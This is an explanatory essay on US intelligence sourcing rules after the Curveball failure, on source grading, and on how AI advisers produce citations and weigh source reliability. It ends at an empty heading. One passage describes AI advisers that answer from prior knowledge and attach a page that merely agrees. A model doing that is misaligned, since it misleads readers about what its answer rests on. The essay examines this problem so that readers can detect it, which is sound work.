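# Sourcing Standards for AI Systems That Advise Analysts and Decision Makers

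## Why do intelligence agencies make analysts show their sources?

Written rules require US intelligence analysts to show where their information came from and describe how good it is in the reports they send to presidents, commanders and desk officers. The rules took their present form after US agencies conspicuously failed in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. They are newly relevant because analysts and decision makers now also take advice from AI systems, which attach their own citations.

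### The estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the joint view of the US intelligence agencies on a question. Members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the one on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in September 2002, during the debate about military action against Iraq. The agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to those weapons, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They had two weeks to write it, according to Thomas Fingar (2008) in *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*. Fingar took part in the process and ran the reform of analysis that followed.

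The drafters judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. (In intelligence work, a judgment is a conclusion that an analyst draws from information and assumptions.) Earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have them. The analysts changed their position because of many reports about mobile laboratories, which Iraq had supposedly built to make biological agents out of sight of inspectors.

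Nearly all of those reports came from one man, codenamed Curveball. The WMD Commission, which the President appointed to examine the failure, reconstructed the story in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq describes him as an Iraqi chemical engineer who had left the country and was talking to a foreign intelligence service. That service passed its notes to the US Defense Department's human intelligence branch, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not let American officers question him. Three other informants had supplied one report each on the subject. The Defense Department had already issued a notice that one of them, a man associated with an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, and the drafters used it.

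Readers of the estimate saw little of this. The drafters attributed their claims about the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources" and called Curveball a defector whom the intelligence community deemed credible. By "credible" they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought it meant he was trustworthy. They did not mention that US agencies had no direct access to him, or that the foreign service found him hard to manage. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew of two further warnings. A second foreign service believed much of what Curveball reported but had written in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Overhead imagery also showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used, which the analysts explained away as a possible Iraqi deception.

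*Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the estimate's summary, did include a general warning: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The warning was true, but it was almost no help to readers deciding how far to trust the passage on laboratories, because it wasn't tied to that judgment or any other.

The failure to say how heavily the assessment relied on Curveball also misled people inside the CIA. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told the head of one of the agency's regional divisions over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", the WMD Commission found, because he assumed that other reporting supported the judgment. He said he learned only around the end of January 2003 that it rested mainly on Curveball. An aide to the CIA's deputy director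 had worked this out in December, and later told the commission's staff that without Curveball the assessment would have rested on one other human source, "but not much more". On 5 February 2003 the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told him of the doubts about Curveball.

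After the invasion, American investigators found no trace of a mobile weapons programme. Travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq during periods when he claimed to have worked on it, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. The commission faulted the agencies for not telling policymakers about their "near-total reliance" on Curveball or describing his serious problems as a source.

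A franker estimate might not have changed much. The commission wrote that policymakers might have believed Curveball anyway, but would at least have had a warning. Fingar doubted that many of them had read the document, since the agencies kept a record of who signed out copies and the list was short. He thought the most serious fault was that analysts argued like lawyers building a case and never seriously considered other explanations. The nuclear part of the estimate supports his view. It relied on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which were real, but most agencies misread what the tubes were for. Better notes on sources would therefore have improved the passage on laboratories much more than the passage on tubes.

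### From the reform law to the first standards

Congress acted before the commission reported, passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. Fingar (2024) recalled in *From Mandate to Results* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Iraq prompted the act. It put a new official, the Director of National Intelligence, over all the intelligence agencies. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, required the Director to put someone in charge of reviewing finished reports. The reviewers were to check whether a report properly described "the quality and reliability of underlying sources", properly expressed uncertainty, and kept the underlying intelligence separate from the analysts' assumptions and judgments.

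The WMD Commission wanted more than after-the-fact review. Its *Analysis* chapter recommended that every finished report include citations so that readers could verify particular statements and, where security allowed, open the underlying reports. It noted that law and science already required this, and that analysts generally had to list their sources for internal review anyway, but the lists were not passed on to customers. It also recommended storing a sourced copy of every analysis, so that when an agency withdrew a report, anyone could find the analyses that relied on it. Such a system is aimed at the failure that occurred with the exile group's informant.

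The commission conceded that some analysts might fear being sidelined by such openness, because any customer could go back to the sources and redo the work. It did not think such checking was a bad thing, since customers should be able to question a judgment and analysts should be able to defend it. It took the need to protect secret informants more seriously as an objection, so it qualified its recommendations with the words "whenever possible".

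The first common standards came in 2007. On 21 June the Director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, on the quality of analysis (Federation of American Scientists, *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, 2007). Directive 206, on sourcing, followed on 17 October. It required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all the significant reporting on which a product's judgments depend (Federation of American Scientists, *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*). The Director's office revised Directive 203 in January 2015 (ODNI, *Objectivity*), and the revised version remains in force.

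Fingar, who put the reforms into effect, described most of the new requirements as a repackaging of methods that good analysts already used. He still met resistance, which was stronger in some agencies than in others. His office trained new analysts from different agencies together and graded samples of each agency's work against the standards. To avoid unhelpful comparisons, it gave each agency only its own results and sent Congress a combined report.

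An estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, finished late in 2007, gives some idea of the change. Fingar told an audience in San Francisco a few months later that it ran to 140 pages with almost 1,500 source notes. The public received a declassified summary of two and a half pages. The number of notes shows diligence but little else, and it comes from the official responsible for the estimate. The analysts' handling of a late batch of intelligence is better evidence of the change. A couple of months into checking it, they saw that a critical judgment could change depending on whether the new material was reliable, and they alerted officials to this before they had made up their minds, which nobody had done for Curveball.

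### How an AI adviser produces an answer

From here on, "AI adviser" means an AI system whose answers inform the judgment of an analyst or decision maker. Most AI advisers are built around a language model, a program that continues text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

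The model acquires this ability in training, when its developers run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts that text well. They then train it further on examples of good answers and feedback on its own answers. Its prior knowledge is whatever it learned this way and can state without being given a document. This knowledge comes without a record of its sources. A model can state that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq because many documents in its training text contained that fact, but its internal numbers include no index linking the fact to those documents.

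A model's context is the text supplied to it when it answers, including the user's question, any earlier conversation, the operator's standing instructions and, in most advisers that cite sources, retrieved documents. If an analyst asks whether a certain port can take large oil tankers, for example, the system typically turns the question into a search query and compares that query with passages in a collection, which may be the open web or an agency's own files. The comparison may use shared words or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The system copies the closest passages into the context, and the model then generates its answer. More elaborate advisers repeat this cycle many times, using the results of each search to form the next query.

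AI systems produce citations in one of two ways. In many systems, the model writes them as part of its answer, because its developers have trained or instructed it to put a reference mark after each claim. In others, a separate program finds the passage that best matches each sentence of the finished answer and attaches a link. Both methods can produce accurate references, but neither records what led the model to write the sentence.

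That gap matters because material can reach an answer by several routes. The model may have learned the harbour's depth during training, from a shipping manual that is now ten years old. The search may have found a page from the port authority. A tool, which is another program the model can use, such as a database or a calculator, may have returned the draught of a loaded tanker. And the analyst may have supplied a fact without noticing, by asking, "Now that the dredging is finished, can the port take large tankers?" If the dredging is not finished, the answer may be wrong even if the documents are good. A reader who checks the citations will probably find the port authority's page, but is much less likely to find the manual or the analyst's remark.

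### Support and dependence

A source supports a claim if a reader who opens the source finds the claim confirmed there. An answer depends on a source if the answer would have been different without it. These two relations are easy to confuse, and most of what follows relies on the distinction.

Suppose a neighbour texts you to ask whether the pharmacy on the corner opens on Sundays. You know it does because you bought cough syrup there last Sunday. To be helpful, you look up the pharmacy's web page, which lists Sunday hours, and send her the link with your answer. The page supports your answer, but your answer didn't depend on it, because you would have said the same if the page had been down.

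Now suppose you have never been there on a Sunday and don't know whether it's open. You search, find a page with Sunday hours, and send your neighbour a yes with the link. You don't notice that the page is for the chain's branch across town. This time your answer depended entirely on the page, since without it you would have said you didn't know. But the page doesn't support your answer, as your neighbour will discover if she reads the address.

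A claim can also be fully supported by its sources and still be false. Curveball's reports supported the claim about mobile laboratories in technical detail, but he had made the laboratories up. It would have helped readers in October 2002 to know that the judgment depended heavily on one man, whom no American officer had been able to question, and that it had little support without him. The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was accurate about the number of informants but badly misleading about how much each of them mattered.

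An AI adviser can go wrong in the same two ways as the helpful neighbour. It can answer from prior knowledge and attach a page that happens to agree, which misleads the reader into thinking the answer came from that page. It can also base an answer on a page it has misread. A careful reader can check whether a source supports the answer by opening it. It is harder to check whether the answer depended on the source, because reading the page won't show whether the answer would have been the same without it. With a human analyst, someone has to ask and trust the reply, or reason it out as the deputy director's aide did in December 2002. With an AI system, they can also run it again without the source and compare the answers.

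The American rules call for analysts to give both references that a reader can check and some account of what their main judgments rest on. Could an agency hold AI advisers to similar rules, and could anyone check whether the advisers complied?

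## What exactly must an analyst tell the reader about sources?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version of Directive 206 dates from 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in 2026.

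Directive 203 applies to every analytic product. Directive 206 applies only to types of product that an agency sends outside the agency and that draw mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Each agency nominates its product types, and ODNI keeps the list. A draft or a note to a colleague in the same agency needs no endnotes.

Both documents follow the usual convention for official rules, in which "shall" and "must" mark a requirement, "should" marks something weaker, and "strongly encouraged" something weaker still. Directive 203 is slightly odd because it requires that all products "shall be consistent with" its standards, but uses "should" in most of its instructions on sources, uncertainty and assumptions.

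### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 sets out nine standards of tradecraft, the intelligence profession's word for its working methods. The first is that analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and describe whatever affects the quality of those sources.

The second standard, on uncertainty, requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

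| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets must add a disclaimer saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale has no term for 0% or 100%. Some of the ranges are wide, so an analyst who lost an important source could lower an estimate from 79% to 56% and still call the event "likely", and a reader who saw only that word would not notice the change.

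Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good a basis the analyst has for the judgment. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance, while someone who has just picked up a strange coin might give the same odds with low confidence. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

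However, the directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. National Intelligence University (2024), using information up to April 2019, found that most agencies used those three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the analysts' assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to settle on "moderate" for most products.

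The paper also shows that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. It gives the example of an analyst who judges that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then reports low confidence in that judgment. The paper reasonably calls this nonsensical, since an analyst with such a poor basis shouldn't be almost certain. A confidence level is therefore a rough signal about sources, but readers can't tell from the word "moderate" whether the problem is one doubtful informant or a hard question.

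### Information, judgments and assumptions

Under the third standard, analysts should make clear which statements are underlying information and which are their own assumptions or judgments. "The trucks arrived on Tuesday" is information if a source reported it, while "The army is preparing to move" is a judgment. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports the argument, such as the belief that the army wouldn't send so many trucks for a routine exercise.

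Analysts should state an assumption openly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument, so that the argument fails without it, or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how a wrong assumption would affect the judgment and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their minds.

This what-if test applies to assumptions. Neither directive tells analysts to explain what would happen to a judgment if a particular source proved wrong. An analyst could largely do so anyway by treating the source's honesty as an assumption. In October 2002 the drafters could have written that their judgment on mobile laboratories assumed Curveball was telling the truth, and that they had little other evidence. Directive 203 would support doing this today, although it doesn't spell out the step.

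### The four sourcing mechanisms

Under Directive 206, a source can be a person, a document, a single passage, a database record or a tweet. Analysts can tell readers about a source in four ways.

| Mechanism | What the reader gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote that identifies a source and lets the reader find it | Mandatory |
| Appended reference citation | A separate entry for background or further reading | Optional |
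| Source descriptor | A short note on the strengths and weaknesses of one source | Mandatory, preferably in the main text, otherwise in the endnote |
| Source summary statement | An assessment of all the sources together | Strongly encouraged |

A source reference citation is much like an academic endnote. It gives the originator, an identifier, the date and usually a title, with a page number if there is one. It also gives the security markings for the source and for the information the analyst took from it.

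A source descriptor gives details that a bibliography leaves out, which may include the source's access to the information, motives, possible bias or expertise, the age of the information, or the chance of deliberate deception. It is written in prose, unlike the letter-and-number grades some organisations use. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the report itself, and must note and explain any substantial change. That rule would have made it harder to relabel an informant as a "credible" defector when American officers couldn't question him. Analysts can write their own descriptors for most public sources.

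A source summary statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group, which of them agree or conflict in a meaningful way, and which matter most to the key judgments. The directive also treats the statement as more important when the product or its sources are more complex, or when there are more sources. *Show Your Work*, Pangea Research's guide to the directive for analysts outside government, explains that the statement is needed because a report might cite fifteen sources, each with a careful descriptor, without revealing that all fifteen draw on the same data, or that the main judgment rests almost entirely on one of them.

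Yet neither directive requires summary statements. Directive 203 repeats that they are "strongly encouraged" and gives the same purpose, explaining which sources are most important. An analyst can therefore obey the mandatory rules on citations and descriptors and still not tell the reader that the whole argument depends on one informant. The WMD Commission's main complaint about the Iraq estimate was an omission of this kind.

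### When does a source need a citation?

An analyst must add a source reference citation when the text names a source directly, as in "according to the port authority". The directive also requires one when a specific judgment, assessment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level "depends on a source".

The second situation covers sources the analysis depends on, so a source doesn't qualify for an endnote merely by being on the same subject. The directive also bars analysts from giving a source reference citation to material that only supplies background, unless the text names it. They may list such material as an appended reference citation, after the source reference citations, with a brief reason for including it, but not solely to show how much they read.

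The directive also has a clause on support, under which the relevance of a cited source should be clear to a reader who opens it. If it won't be, for example because the document makes sense only alongside another one, the analyst must explain in the text why the source is there. So the directive already contains both of the relations that were separate in the example of the neighbour with the pharmacy link. The analysis should depend on the source, and a reader who opens the source should be able to see why.

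The directive doesn't define "depends," however, and the line between source reference citations and appended citations isn't always clear. Appended citations are for material that doesn't "expressly affect or support" any specific part of the analysis. Suppose an analyst has already reached a judgment and then finds a report that confirms it without changing either the judgment or the confidence level. The judgment would be the same without the report, so in that sense it doesn't depend on it. But the report does support the judgment, so it isn't background either. Most analysts would probably give it a source reference citation, and a reader then couldn't distinguish it from a report that changed the analyst's mind.

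Analysts should also cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. If a newspaper summarises a government report, the analyst should cite the report. This makes checking easier, because each retelling can introduce errors. It also helps protect against circular reporting, in which several apparently independent reports come from one origin. For example, an analyst who traces three articles back to one press release will cite the press release once.

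Directive 206 calls for enough information about sources to help the reader "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". Another directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, also warns against long source lists, because officials have to decide whether they can share a product more widely, and shorter sourcing speeds up that decision.

ODNI's *Source Citations*, a technical specification, defines a machine-readable format for the endnotes. Its purposes include making it easier to trace judgments back to the information that agencies collected and letting collectors count how often analysts use their reports. Decorative citations would mislead readers and also inflate that count, making a collector's reports look more useful than they were.

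### Records, emergencies and public release

Web pages change and telephone calls leave no record, so the agency must keep its own record of any such source that its analysts cite, for at least one year. If a product's judgments are meant to hold for a stated period, as in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. It could therefore discard the source records for a ten-year forecast after five years. The agency must also keep the fully sourced product as a document of record and send a copy to a central library.

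In a crisis, analysts may send out a product before its sourcing is complete, but they must reissue it with full sourcing as soon as they can and within 30 days. An agency can also ask for an exemption from particular provisions, but only for a whole type of product and only if it expects urgent operational circumstances to repeatedly prevent compliance. It must apply in writing to a deputy director at ODNI and explain the obstacle.

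If the standard endnote elements don't suit a new kind of source, the agency must tell ODNI, which can then write a supplementary standard. ODNI issued one in December 2024 for publicly and commercially available information, according to FAS.

When an agency releases a product publicly, it first removes the sourcing information. In versions with a lower classification that stay inside government, officials should keep the sourcing where possible, editing or removing it only when necessary. ODNI requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and probability terms in a sanitised version to match the original. A member of the public may therefore read the same "likely" as the president without seeing the sourcing behind it.

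### An invented example: the missile test

A small made-up case shows how the pieces fit together, and it will be useful again later. Analysts want to know whether a foreign government will test a medium-range missile within the next 30 days. They have four sources:

- **S1** is an informant in the defence ministry. A colleague told him that launch crews had received orders to prepare a test.
- **S2** is a satellite image that shows fuel trucks at the launch site.
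- **S3** is a news story about the preparations. It quotes an unnamed official who had read the informant's report.
- **S4** is an eleven-year-old study of the country's missile programme.

The analysts conclude that a test is likely, and put the probability at 70%. Their report might read as follows, with the security markings left out:

> We judge that the government is likely (70%) to test a medium-range missile within 30 days.[1, 2] We have moderate confidence in this judgment because our most important source has only second-hand access. An informant reports that launch crews have received orders to prepare a test.[1] A satellite image shows six fuel trucks at the launch site.[2] A newspaper has also reported preparations, but its account comes from the same informant.[3] We assume that the trucks are there for a launch. If they are there for a training exercise, a test is less likely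 than we have judged.

The judgment comes first and the information follows in a separate paragraph. The likelihood and the confidence level have a sentence each, and the linchpin assumption appears with its consequence. The endnotes supply the rest:

> **1.** Informant report 1147, 2 May. *Descriptor:* The informant works in the ministry but has no role in missile launches. He heard about the orders from a colleague and has not seen them. His earlier reports on ministry staffing were accurate, but he has not reported on missiles before. We pay him for information.
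>
> **2.** Satellite image 0503, taken 3 May. *Descriptor:* The image is clear and covers the whole launch site, but it cannot show why the trucks are there. Staff at the site may have known when the satellite would pass.
>
> **3.** News story, "Missile crews told to get ready", 5 May. *Descriptor:* The story quotes one unnamed official, who relied on the report in note 1. It adds no information of its own.
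>
> **Appended reference.** Study of the country's missile programme, published eleven years ago. We include it for readers who want the history.

S3 has an endnote only because the text mentions it. If the analysts had left the newspaper out, they would have cited only S1 under the rule on original sources. They had good reason to mention it, since many of their readers will have seen the story and may take it for confirmation. S4 doesn't qualify for a numbered endnote because no part of the judgment depends on it.

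Up to this point the analysts have mostly done what the rules require or expect. They could stop here. A careful reader could work out from the descriptors that three endnotes amount to two independent sources, but would still have to guess how much each one matters. The source summary statement removes the guesswork:

> This judgment rests on one informant and one satellite image. The informant matters most, because the claim that crews have orders to prepare a test comes only from him. Without his information, we would no longer judge a test likely. The image is independent of him and fits his account, but it would also fit an exercise. The news story only repeats his claim, so it does not corroborate it.

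The last sentence goes further than Directive 206, which encourages analysts to name their most important sources. These analysts have also stated what would happen without one of them. For a reader who has begun to doubt the informant, this is the most useful sentence in the statement. Someone could also test the claim by giving only the image and the old study to a second team of analysts and asking for their estimate.

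### How well do analysts comply?

Outsiders can't learn this from published estimates, because the agencies have removed the sourcing. They have to rely on what current and former officials report about internal reviews.

In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) describes the main grading scheme. Each year a group at ODNI takes a random sample of products from across the agencies and marks them from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. Two graders mark each product separately and then agree on the scores, and a third person reviews them. The group doesn't grade accuracy because it is too hard to determine. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs a similar scheme, with graders from a different division than the one that wrote the product.

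According to Riehle, the DIA's head of analysis said in 2010 that the agency's products had steadily improved against the standards. Bishop (2024) wrote in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that the standards had steadily improved analysis across the agencies, as measured by the graders, but he cited a 2011 article for this. Both pieces of evidence therefore predate the current directives, and neither author gives a separate score for sourcing.

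The grades themselves may be unreliable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people would give the same report the same marks. They trained 15 people with postgraduate experience in the humanities to use a lightly edited version of ODNI's scoring guide, then had each person mark the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single grader's reliability was 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging the marks of two graders raised it to 0.498, and averaging three raised it to 0.608, just inside the "good" range. With all 15 graders, it reached 0.897.

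The researchers recommended at least three graders, and ODNI's procedure comes close to that. Professional graders may also do better than humanities postgraduates with two hours of training. But the invented problems included all the information needed to solve them, so the study hardly tested whether graders can judge how well an analyst has chosen and described real sources, which is the difficult part of grading sourcing.

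A tired or bored grader might also just tick boxes, a concern that Riehle attributes to Tim van Gelder, a critic of the scheme. A source summary statement could then earn a mark for being there even if the reader learned nothing from it. Outside researchers have had trouble examining the problem because the document describing the scoring guide did not appear to be public when van Gelder discussed it in *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019).

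Training has been uneven too. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covered the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. It found that new analysts at the three centres and military analysts at Cyber Command had received no training in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cyber Command had been reviewing its products voluntarily, but it stopped the reviews in March 2020 and had not resumed them three years later. The inspector general withheld the number of products each organisation had reviewed. In December 2022 Congress made annual training on the standards compulsory for the intelligence agencies, and Directive 203 now includes that requirement.

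Public retractions are rare and don't help much in estimating how often citations fail. CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 products withdrawn or substantially revised, which a presidential advisory board had picked from hundreds published over a decade. The agency said the products fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent, but it identified no specific fault in their sourcing. Stabile, in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of the withdrawn reports and argued that its analysis was strong and that the decision was political.

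Even if grades were reliable, graders could not check how much a judgment depended on each source. They can see whether a judgment has an endnote and whether the descriptor is informative, and with access to the source they can check that it supports the claim. But for the missile report, they would have to take the analysts' word that the informant mattered most.

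## How are sources graded, and can an AI system grade them?

Before analysts can tell a reader which source matters most, someone has to decide how far to believe each one. Many military and intelligence organisations record that decision as a letter and a number. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the system during the Second World War, which is why people call it the Admiralty Code, although "NATO system" is also common. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's doctrine on intelligence procedures, gives these scales:

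| Number | The information is | Letter | The source is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | completely credible | A | completely reliable |
| 2 | probably true | B | usually reliable |
| 3 | possibly true | C | fairly reliable |
| 4 | doubtful | D | not usually reliable |
| 5 | improbable | E | unreliable |
| 6 | impossible to judge | F | impossible to judge |

A report that is probably true, from a source that is usually reliable, gets a B2. The letter rates the source, mainly on its past record, so a new informant gets an F. An F means only that the evaluator can't tell how reliable the source is, so it isn't the worst grade. The number rates the report's content and how well it fits other information.

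NATO tells evaluators to rate the source's reliability and the information's credibility independently. An excellent source can pass on a false rumour (A5), and a habitual liar can report something that three other people have confirmed (E1). Separate ratings also prevent double counting. If an evaluator marks a report "probably true" only because the source is good, a reader who weighs both ratings will count the source's record twice.

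It is hard to keep the rating of a source's reliability separate from the rating of a report's credibility. If an informant has been right nine times out of ten, his record is a good reason to believe his next report. The two ratings can stay separate only if the credibility number measures how well the report fits the other evidence, regardless of who sent it. But a label like "probably true" encourages the evaluator to give an overall verdict, which should sensibly take the informant's record into account.

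The grades also serve a different purpose from the source descriptors in American finished intelligence. An evaluator grades a raw report before analysis begins, and a computer can then sort thousands of reports by grade. A descriptor is written in prose, so it can explain why a source is weak. A grade of D could mean that an informant lies for money or that he is honest but careless, and a reader would want to treat the two differently. NATO asks evaluators to consider whether the source had access to the information, but the code has no separate place to record the answer. Readers of a descriptor, though, must judge for themselves how much each weakness matters.

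### Do the grades mean the same thing to everyone?

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports a study of how 37 US Army captains finishing a course for intelligence officers interpreted these grades. In one task, the captains imagined a report that their camp would be attacked the next day and estimated the chance of an attack given the report's grade. For a report from a "fairly reliable" source with no number for accuracy, their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%. For the 25 combinations of letter and number from A1 to E5, the highest and lowest estimates differed by an average of 45 percentage points.

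The captains agreed much better about the order of the grades. Samet compared each pair of captains' rankings of the 25 combinations and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So the captains could use the code to decide which of two reports to believe more, but it was much less useful for judging how likely either report was to be true.

Samet also tested whether the captains treated the scales as independent. He gave them one half of a grade and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Only 10 of the 37 answered as if the letter and number were unrelated, although all had just reread the relevant part of the Army manual. The others expected a B to come with a 2 and a C with a 3.

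Evaluators in the field behaved similarly. In an Army exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968, evaluators graded fewer than half of the reports. Of the grades they assigned, 87% were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some correlation between the letter and the number is expected, because good sources send more true reports than bad ones, but a grade shared by three-quarters of the graded reports gives a reader very little information.

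When the letter and the number disagreed, Samet's captains mostly followed the number. A drop of one step in the number lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of two steps in the letter. More recent evidence is less clear. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to rate combinations of letters and numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 as more trustworthy. For less extreme pairs, such as A3 and C1, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. A sample of 175 members of the public gave broadly similar answers, although few of them had seen the scales before.

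In the 2025 study, Kelly and colleagues found that when analysts saw the same grade again, they rated matching grades, like A1 and E5, no more consistently than mismatched ones. This largely overturned the result of an earlier experiment by David Mandel, who also co-authored the 2025 study, and colleagues, which had suggested that mismatched grades make analysts less consistent. The earlier scoring formula favoured extreme ratings, which people tend to give to matching grades. Kelly and colleagues used a formula that didn't, and applied it to both the new data and the old.

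Critics have proposed several replacements. Samet suggested a single number for the probability that a report is true, which would already take the source's record into account. That would remove most of the ambiguity, but if the source later turned out to be a fabricator, a reader couldn't tell how much of the number had depended on his reputation. Mandel and Daniel Irwin have proposed a list of questions for evaluators to ask themselves about each item, and have also suggested combining judgments from several people. The second idea has some support from the study by Marcoci and colleagues, in which averaging three graders' marks made the grading of whole reports much more reliable. Icard would replace the code with a nine-cell grid that classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Kelly and colleagues left it to future studies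 to test such alternatives against the Admiralty Code.

### A grade for the missile informant

The informant in the missile example, S1, reported that launch crews had received orders to prepare a test. What grade should that report get?

The letter comes first. His earlier reports were accurate, which suggests a B. But they were about staffing at the ministry, not missiles, and he heard about the orders from a colleague. One could even argue for an F, since the information comes from the colleague and the analysts know nothing about him. A C seems fairest.

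To assign the number, the evaluator needs other evidence about the orders. The satellite image shows fuel trucks at the launch site, which fits the report but would also fit an exercise. The newspaper story doesn't count, because it came from the same informant. The report is therefore rated "possibly true", and the full grade is C3.

A more generous evaluator could give the same report a B2 by relying on the informant's good record and treating the trucks as real confirmation. On average, Samet's captains gave an event a 60% probability when the report was graded C3 and 81% when it was graded B2. Under Directive 203, those are "likely" and "very likely". The averages are fifty years old and come from 37 officers, so they are not a sound conversion table, but they show how much two defensible grading choices can change a reader's estimate.

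The C3 can also lead the analysts to count the satellite image twice. The evaluator used the image to arrive at the 3, and the analysts cite it as separate evidence for their judgment, so they double-count it if they take the C3 to be a fact about the informant alone. The descriptor in their endnote avoids this because it describes only the informant. It also includes the facts that he is paid and that his knowledge is second-hand, which readers can't recover from "C3".

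### Do language models give weight to reliable sources?

An AI adviser could grade sources itself, or it could adjust its answers based on a human evaluator's grades. Either way, grading is useful only if the adviser's answers depend on how reliable a source is.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarizes studies from 2022 to 2024. They suggested that when documents in the context disagreed, models tended to follow the passage that was most relevant to the question, agreed with their prior knowledge, appeared most often or came from another language model. The models in those studies are now old, and newer experiments have had more mixed results.

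Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran the most direct test in *What Counts as Evidence?*. They wrote 500 short scenarios in which sources disagree about, for example, where something is or who has custody of it. In the main comparison, one source had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each of 13 models which source had the better record. In a separate conversation, they asked which claim the model would support. Then they swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged and asked again.

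If a model's choice depended entirely on the records, every answer should flip after the swap, a change of 100 percentage points. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the choices shifted when only the order of the text changed, which ideally would be zero.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change when the records were swapped | Change when the text order was swapped |
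|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 43.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 8.2 points |

All seven models could identify the more reliable source almost every time, but in several of them the source's reliability barely affected the answer. The order of the text affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers far more than the sources' records did.

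Zhang and colleagues didn't mark any choice as right or wrong, because their scenarios leave the dispute unresolved. But suppose that exactly one of the two claims is true and that nothing else favours either. A report from a source that is right half the time can then be ignored. A source that is right 7 times in 8 makes its claim seven times as likely as the other, a probability of 87.5%. A model that must choose should therefore always pick the claim from the source with the better record. An adviser that reported the 87.5% would be more useful still, because a choice alone doesn't show how much doubt remains.

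A model that responded weakly to track records could still respond strongly to other evidence. GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to the records, but its choices moved by 75 points when two reports came from separate observations instead of one shared observation. The same change moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points. Analysts need to tell separate observations from shared ones to spot circular reporting.

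Assigning a letter grade to one record is harder than picking the better of two, because a grade has to make sense without a comparison. There is less evidence on whether models can assign grades, and it is less encouraging. In a follow-up test, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly more than 99% of the time, but it recovered both sources' exact scores in only 54.5% of cases. It never recognised when two records were equally good or equally bad. Grok 4.3 handled both the equal and the unequal cases correctly.

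### Does it help to tell the model?

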